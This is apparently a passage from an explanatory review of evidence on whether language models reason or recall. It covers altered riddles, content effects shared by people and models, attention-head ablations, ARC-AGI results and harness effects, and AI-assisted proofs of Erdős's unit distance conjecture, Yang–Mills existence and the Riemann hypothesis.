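| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Across the nine models, those that had memorised more riddles also solved more of the unaltered ones (a rank correlation of 0.88), but this could mean that better models are better at both. Comparing riddles gives stronger evidence that models were recalling answers. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high. If the chance of success started at 50%, it would rise to about 59% for the riddle and fall to about 43% for the altered version. A remembered answer would help with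 the original and hurt with the altered version, which general ability would not be expected to do.

A model that had memorised a riddle could still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the same number of riddles, but Gemini got 86.0% of the altered versions right and Claude got 34.6%. Gemini treated very few of the altered versions as trick questions, while every other model did so with more than a third. Gemini may have recalled the original riddle and then detected that the details had changed.

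### Results with extended reasoning

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have differed because it wrote a long chain of thought before answering. Fascendini and colleagues state that extended reasoning was off for all nine models, but they turned thinking off only for Qwen3.5 and used default settings for the rest. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro thinks at the highest level by default and doesn't support the minimal setting. Users can't disable thinking in Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google's *Gemini thinking* page. Both Gemini models therefore probably reasoned at length. If so, that may have helped the newer one, but the older one still got fewer than half of the altered versions right.

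In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight pairs of models on probability problems. One model in each pair used a chain of thought and the other did not. Accuracy averaged 96% on textbook exercises and 59% on counterintuitive problems, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84%. When the researchers disguised famous paradoxes while keeping their structure, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, and the models without a chain of thought did worst.

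They also reversed one paradox, the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch, because the first choice was right only a third of the time. In the altered version, two sheep replace the goats. The contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other, and the host happens to reveal the ordinary one. There are three equally likely starting points:

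| Behind the chosen door | Chance that the host reveals the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|
| Wanted sheep | 1 |
| Car | 1/2 |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 |

The chance that the wanted sheep is behind the chosen door is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/2), or two thirds, and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching. The problem is harder than the cowboy question, so a wrong answer doesn't have to come from memory, but someone who recognised the original would also recommend switching.

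In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o. It solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. Even so, o3 failed on about two in five variants, although leading models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly. Differences in training may explain part of the gap between the two models.

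Long reasoning didn't seem to help models in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), where the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high often fell by more than 60% on subtly changed school problems. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that replaced the conditions in a simple card problem with those of a more complicated, familiar one. When a chain of thought starts from the wrong problem, making it longer can just develop the wrong solution further.

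Malek and colleagues checked whether models could do the easier reasoning at all. They made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, there are 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts changes by zero or three. For one colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so they must start out differing by a multiple of three, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

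The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, so after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. Models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the trivial ones, often reusing steps from the harder solution. The researchers then rewrote the trivial puzzles in new settings, such as one about football fans who change teams when they meet. Every model did better on these than on the trivial versions in the original wording, although the logic was the same. This is good evidence that memory of the original puzzle interfered with reasoning the models could otherwise do.

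Larger models don't necessarily resist this interference better. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on altered medical cases and found no meaningful correlation between size and robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed the original cases better than weaker models did, but it followed the misleading pattern in 60.9% of the altered cases, significantly more often than the weaker models.

A familiar kind of question can also mislead models, even when it isn't adapted from a famous riddle. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini and DeepSeek, asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The team wrote 1,145 questions with a hidden obstacle of this sort. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, spotted the obstacle and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These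 figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the team kept questions that had fooled a strong model.

The models often had the necessary knowledge. Many that had gone along with an impossible plan could identify the obstacle when the researchers removed the original task and asked about it directly. Some had noticed it the first time. GLM-5.1 went ahead anyway in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the problem. Simple changes to the prompt greatly improved the results, so applying that knowledge was much of the difficulty.

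### Content effects in human reasoning

People also reason differently about problems that have the same logical form. The best-known example is a card task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and participants must turn over only the cards that could break it. The correct choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 4.

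Most people solve the problem when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. They check the beer drinker and the under-age customer, who correspond to A and 7. Psychologists disagree about why the familiar content helps, but people with a general method for rules of this form should do about as well on both versions.

Everyday knowledge can also interfere when people know the rule. In 2013, the psychologist Gary Lupyan found that people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones were slow to recognise 798 as even, and often called it odd. Wu, Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect in the language models they tested, which judged arguments more accurately when the premises were true in the real world, although the truth of the premises doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them.

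### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people and models share content effects on questions about everyday cause and effect. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a missing word and asked them to choose the more likely of two options. In one scenario, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models tended to answer "warmer". Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

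People were right 71% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy varied widely with the kind of situation:

| Situation | Example | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object | Ali pours water into an empty cup | 92% |
| An action leaves an object unchanged | Ali fills the sink while an empty glass stands on the table | 79% |
| Compass direction of a distant place | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around | 64% |
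| Compass direction of a nearby object | A box is east of Ali, who turns around | 58% |

An object that is north of you stays north of you when you turn around, so questions about a distant city and a nearby box should be equally easy. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched people's, did poorly in many of the same situations as people. Its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across question types, but less strongly across individual questions of the same type.

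These mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan repeated some questions that people in a second group had answered wrongly. People were much more likely to miss a question the second time if they had missed it the first, and they wrote explanations for their wrong answers. They could also usually answer the soup question in reverse, working out that the soup was on the table when told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder. Like the models in the car-wash study, they seem to have had the relevant knowledge without always using it.

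Small changes in content made a large difference. When there was coffee on the table instead of soup, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, compared with fewer than 1% when there was stew. Ordinary carelessness doesn't easily explain this gap. Many participants may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, which would not be bad reasoning, since people usually mention a stove because it matters to the story, and stew is heated on a stove. Coffee on a table is more likely to be already made. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, and they think that people fill in unstated context from what they know about the objects. Asking participants where they imagined the stew to be would help show whether they read the story differently or made a mistake about heat.

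The strongest models made fewer of these errors. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human score, while Gemma-4-12b got only 61%. The two stronger models' answers resembled human ones less closely. To answer this test as people do, a model must also make their mistakes, so greater accuracy eventually makes it less humanlike.

### Removing parts of a model

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models responsible for the humanlike answers. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. For each question, they wrote some variants that changed a detail that affects the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and others that changed a detail that shouldn't affect it, such as replacing a painting with a mountain.

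They ran a model on the original question, replaced one attention head's output with the output that head gave on a variant, and measured how much the answer changed. They called a head content-sensitive if variants like the mountain changed the answer more, and abstraction-sensitive if variants like "south" did. Gemma-4-12b had both kinds of head.

Finally, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off growing numbers of heads of each kind by setting their outputs to zero. Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match between Gemma's answers and people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off randomly chosen ones did. The difference also appeared in the average over 15 models. They conclude that the models answer in humanlike ways because they match patterns.

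The experiment shows that the content-sensitive heads contribute to the resemblance, but it may not show more than that. Switching off these heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than switching off the others, so part of the lost resemblance may have come from general damage. In Gemma, the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where a disruption affects all later layers. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better comparison.

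The result also follows partly from the definitions. People answered differently about coffee and stew, and a head that responds the same way to both can't help predict that difference. This matters most in the follow-up experiment, which compared scenarios that differed only in the object. A more demanding test would be to remove the content-sensitive heads and see whether the model becomes better at giving the same answer for both objects.

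### Opposite errors and shared errors

The two studies seem to disagree, since models and people made opposite errors on riddles but similar ones on everyday questions. The difference is probably due mainly to what each had learned beforehand. Riddles circulate on the web with their solutions, so a model may have read the same one many times, while most people know only a few. The model is therefore likely to repeat the familiar solution even when the riddle has been altered to remove the trick. A person who has never heard the riddle can answer the altered version correctly just by reading it literally.

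People and models probably share the misleading association in the soup question. People know from experience that turning on a stove heats food, and models learn this from what people have written. The question doesn't resemble a famous puzzle that only the models would have memorised. Both groups can therefore answer wrongly by following a common association when an important detail points to a different answer.

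The choice of models matters too. The riddle study used mostly large commercial models, while 42 of the 46 models in the everyday study were open models with at most 33 billion parameters. One of these open models matched people best, whereas the strongest models were more accurate than people on everyday questions. In addition, Fascendini and colleagues compared average scores on two kinds of question, while Studdiford and Lupyan mainly measured whether the same questions were hard for people and models. The same questions can be hard for both groups even when their average scores are very different, so the results don't contradict each other.

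Neither team measured how people reason, either. In the riddle study, people looked for tricks much more often when there was one to find. This is evidence of flexibility, but it doesn't show that they would answer correctly if they remembered the original riddle well. People do fail when they know the original well. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer two, even though they know that the story is about Noah. A closer comparison with the models would have people learn the original riddles and their solutions, then answer the altered versions some time later.

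Studdiford and Lupyan's evidence about people is also indirect. They removed parts of models and inferred that people probably use a similar process because people make similar errors. But language models learn by predicting what people write, so they would tend to reproduce common human errors whatever process caused those errors in people. A person might make the mistake about the soup by association, by running a mental model with the wrong starting assumption, or by guessing what the questioner meant. The consistency of the errors counts against random guessing, but any of the three processes could produce it.

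Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can form abstract models of cause and effect. They point out that someone who gives the wrong compass direction can often step back and see the mistake. They argue that everyday reasoning is mostly pattern matching, but allow that people can reason in other ways with effort or with tools such as diagrams and written methods.

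## ARC-AGI and tests of unfamiliar tasks

Another way to rule out remembered answers is to write problems unlike anything in the training data. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that François Chollet began in 2019. When its third version appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By September one of them had scored 99.9%, and there are at least three explanations for the rise.

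### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet introduced the first puzzles alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper that defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knew and how much experience it had. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. A third program might play just as well without learning anything, by following a list of moves that an expert wrote. Skill at a task is therefore little evidence of intelligence unless we know what the system started with and how much it practised.

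A test of this kind needs tasks that nobody has practised and that require little background knowledge. Chollet's puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, or the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, each grid having up to 30 × 30 cells. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the input into the output and apply it to a new input.

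In a made-up example, the first pair's input contains a large blue square outline and a small one with a gap in its side. The output is identical except that the inside of the large square is yellow. The rule could be to fill the largest shape or to fill closed shapes. In the second pair, the small outline is closed and the large one has the gap. Only the small one is filled, so the rule can't depend on size. The test input has four outlines, and the solver must fill only the two that are closed.

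People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

### How the grid puzzles fell

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search. The software tried combinations of hand-written operations until one turned every example input into its output. Similar programs dominated for the next three years. Language models improved at most other tests as they grew, but did badly at this one. Like Chollet, the foundation explains this by saying that such models only interpolate between patterns in their training data.

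Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle during the test. One method was to have a language model write programs to solve the puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a June 2024 system by Ryan Greenblatt that generated and refined thousands of candidate programs per puzzle and scored 43%. This method can work even when most of the programs are wrong, because testing them on the puzzle's example pairs rules out most of the wrong ones.

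Another method was test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in the test puzzles before it answers. It reached 53.5% on the first version's private puzzles in 2024. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that trained entirely during the test, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It also learned a separate vector for each puzzle. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so the network mainly needed to generalise to new combinations of them.

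CompressARC, a system from 2025, used even less data. It trained on one puzzle at a time and nothing else, so it can't have remembered solutions from other puzzles. ARC Prize gives its score as roughly 20–34% on the first version of ARC-AGI, but it scored only about 4% on the second.

Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 did far better on ARC-AGI than ordinary language models. A chain of thought lets a model propose a rule, test it on the examples and revise it. The ARC Prize Foundation regards these systems as the first language models with any fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned solutions.

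ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires several steps of reasoning per puzzle, and people take about 300 seconds on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The entry combined test-time training with practice on computer-generated puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% a year later, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

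Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so these teams couldn't call the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model independently wrote and tested programs, and their answers were then inspected and revised. Program search, reasoning and a harness all contributed, and Frieder found no single component that accounted for the result.

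The foundation suspects that familiarity with ARC also helped the commercial models. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the usual colour codes in ARC puzzles. The prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither the colours nor ARC, so the model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material.

A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts. After millions of these, almost any hidden puzzle would closely resemble some in the training data, much as Hasson and colleagues' dense samples left no gaps in the sine wave. The colour codes don't prove that Google did this, or show how much Gemini's score depended on familiarity.

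### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. Each game has at least six levels, which introduce new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones.

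The designers avoided letters, numbers, everyday symbols and resemblances to existing video games. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as separate programs for each. Beyond the easy first level, random play was supposed to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and the last 55 are for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

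### Human players and squared efficiency

The foundation paid members of the public to play each game once, usually about ten people per game. It counts how many actions each person needed to complete a level and uses the median as the human baseline. A model's score for that level is

(human actions / model actions)²

with a small bonus allowed for beating the baseline. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline gives 25%. Squaring makes it hard to earn much by trying everything. In official runs the software goes further and stops a model after five times the human count, so the model that needed 100 actions would actually get nothing.

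Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15, so a model that matched people on the first level and completed no others would score 6.7%. An average below 1% therefore means that a model seldom completed even the easy levels efficiently.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it switched to the median player because one lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard. It estimated that this change and a change to the cap on level scores would together raise scores by about half a percentage point.

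At least two people finished each game, which is all the foundation means when it says, as it often does, that people can solve 100% of them. In the published records for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

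The median also covers only players who completed the level, so on late levels of hard games it comes from the few who got that far. This makes the standard more demanding than "median human" suggests. However, people earned a bonus for finishing a game and nothing extra for using fewer actions. A model can also take any amount of time between moves, since only actions in the game count.

### Scores below 1%

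When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and examines 160 recordings of their play on the public games.

Models often identified what a key did but not why it mattered. They also misidentified new games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions following rules that didn't apply. This error resembles those on altered riddles, but here a vague visual likeness was enough to trigger the wrong memory.

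A model could win a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. The model kept the same theory and never recovered.

The foundation used coding agents to compare the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and had a person check the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode in which it was asked to explain more, so it may not match what the model did in its scored runs.

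By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI thought Sol's low score was partly due to the foundation's harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record of play when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

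### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
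|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Oddly, Astra did better under the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps, with no reasoning, it worked through the tasks in its visible replies, which that harness can carry forward.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, the foundation had hypothesised that AI systems would need much more exploration than people even when they could finish a game. It now thinks this is true of brute-force methods, but that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the mechanics.

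Astra was less efficient on cost, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

In its notes on the games, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and planned sequences of moves, such as which parts of a mechanism to extend and by how much. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Little of this shorthand or code would have been necessary if Astra had merely recognised a familiar game.

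Scores have since risen further. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard-harness score, 81.2%. Tufa Labs won the offline competition with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the grand prize.

### How much the harness did

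In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning, but only 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses.

The harness mattered, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because Astra did much better than its predecessor, Sol, with either kind of harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. With OpenAI's July settings, which resembled the adapter, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games.

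What a harness adds also matters. The adapter gives the model a better memory of its own work but contains no information about the games. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so withholding that memory from a model makes the comparison less fair. In remarks published in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings available to all users, as long as testers report them and their cost. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

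The foundation had seen that scores from such harnesses can be misleading. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but the model still scored 0% on a second. The foundation also released a harness that gets a perfect score on the public games by replaying human solutions.

Other harnesses, such as Retrodict on the community leaderboard, supply a method. Retrodict requires the model's proposed rules to reproduce everything it has recorded so far before it takes another action. Its developer reported 99.9% on the public games in July 2026, before Astra existed. The harness imposed part of the scientific method, so the model doesn't deserve all the credit for the reasoning. However, ARC Prize reports in its account of a mid-year prize that Tufa Labs found its model did worse with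 hand-crafted tools than when it improvised.

### Practice on similar games

Training on similar games could also have helped. The format had been public since a preview in July 2025, and a developer could generate thousands of imitations, as with the grid puzzles. The foundation warned of this in April, but its report on Astra gives no information about whether OpenAI had done it. The jump from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to Astra's 62.7% took about four months, which fits either targeted practice or a general improvement.

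Even after practising on other games, Astra would still have had to find out what each key did and what the goal was in the hidden ones. Its low action counts mean that it did so from few observations, which is good evidence that it adapted as it played.

But Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier experience, which action efficiency leaves out. A model that had already played a million grid games would deserve less credit for the same score than one playing its first. People bring earlier experience too, including years of video games.

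A better test would change the format. Researchers could keep the difficulty but replace the grid and keys with something no developer had prepared for. If the score stayed about as high, practice on similar games would be a poor explanation for it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, considers the symbolic models that Astra builds a real advance that he had long argued for, but regards their robustness as the main open question. The foundation acknowledges that its games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals that most other problems lack.

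The results are therefore evidence of adaptation to new games of a known general type, with help from better memory. Frieder's system is further evidence that this can happen without changing the network. Without training on the test games, it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard by testing guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and saving what it learned in files. One of Frieder's selected entries used weights from earlier reward training, so here too the format may not have been entirely new.

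### Chollet's current view

In 2017 Chollet held that deep learning was incapable of reasoning, but he no longer does. The April paper, which lists him as benchmark designer, credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence. It argues that these models can automate a task only if they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. This seems to overstate the difference, since most people fail Wason's card task unless the rule concerns something familiar.

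Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), apparently because of Astra's results, and said that progress was twice as fast as he had foreseen. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed, doesn't claim that the model has reached AGI. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will concentrate on tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

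## Proofs of open problems in mathematics

A model that scores high on ARC-AGI may have trained on similar games. Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test, because training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found, though it may contain all the parts of one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous problem that had been open since 1946, and nine mathematicians then worked out which parts of its proof were new.

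### Points at distance one

Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest possible number of pairs at distance 1 among n points in a plane. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

Erdős did better by using longer distances within the grid. Two grid points that are a columns and b rows apart are at a distance of √(a² + b²). The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, once we count every order and direction. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1 and gives about 8n pairs. Using 1,105 instead of 65 gives about 16n. Larger numbers need larger grids, however, and the best choice gives only about

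n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would eventually stay below n^(1 + δ). He offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

The model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart. Its proof gave no value for δ. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, gave a simplified proof in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Will Sawin, raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Even with δ at 0.014, the bound for 10^100 points is only about 25 times as many pairs as points, but any fixed δ above zero is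 enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

According to OpenAI (2026), the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no software to organise its search. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and two colleagues checked the proof. Alon and colleagues add that the mathematics came from a single attempt, and that people later used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation.

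### Larger and larger number systems

One can write the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two factors among these numbers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + i) / (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) / 5

This number is at distance exactly 1 from zero, because 3² + 4² = 5², so adding it to any point gives a point at distance 1 from the original.

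The new proof does the same with larger number systems, called number fields. In the fields it uses, each number has f complex coordinates instead of one, so the system forms a grid in a space of many dimensions. A suitable prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors. There is a choice to make for each pair, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with f. A counting argument shows that enough of these combinations, though not all, yield a usable number, which has length 1 in all f coordinates.

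The proof then takes the grid points inside a box of fixed size and keeps only one coordinate of each, which places them in a plane. Suppose that this gives at most B^f points and at least A^f pairs, with A greater than B. Then

number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log A / log B)

For example, with A = 110 and B = 100, the exponent is about 1.02. It stays the same as f increases, so larger number fields give larger sets of points that all exceed Erdős's limit by a fixed power.

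For A to exceed B, the grids must not become too sparse as f increases, and the chosen prime must keep splitting completely. Golod and Shafarevich's 1964 work on class field towers provides infinite sequences of fields with these properties.

### Which parts were new

Most of the proof's ingredients had already been published. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had constructed towers of number fields in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. The counting argument resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007. Other mathematicians had used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Alon and colleagues say the new step was to let the size of the number field grow without limit in this problem, and that the key novelty was the two lemmas that turn this into points in a plane.

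Sawin explains why experts could easily have missed it. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number field and take more and more of its points. Every field then gives the same rate as Erdős's original, so nothing suggests that a larger one would help. The model instead kept the box fixed and enlarged the field. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found this daunting because such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

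The mathematicians differed on how impressive this was. Arul Shankar studied the model's chain of thought and saw that the model tried a wide range of ideas quickly, mostly for counterexamples, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. He concluded that current models can have original and ingenious ideas. Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he saw that the construction extended Erdős's own, though he still considered the extension far from trivial. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time spent studying the proof, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a team.

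Wood also warns that one success doesn't show how often models present false proofs. Daniel Litt notes that the best results have come from giving models whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solve. We therefore can't judge the model's reliability from the unit distance proof, but the proof does show that a model can produce a solution that was not in its training data.

### Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis

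In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. "Pure" means that the theory includes the carriers of the force but no matter. Yang and Mills introduced theories of this type in 1954 (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*). Physicists use one to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half, which concerns the theory's lowest possible mass, was still open in late November.

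OpenAI supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Wood had the same complaint about the unit distance proof. Readers therefore can't judge how original such a proof is from its references, and have to rely on experts who know the literature.

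In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is another of the Millennium problems. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from a set of well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. This would limit how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula estimates about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that, from 2,657 onwards, the formula's error at x is less than (√x · ln x) / (8π), or about 550 at a million.

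*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore a joint result, unlike the unit distance proof.

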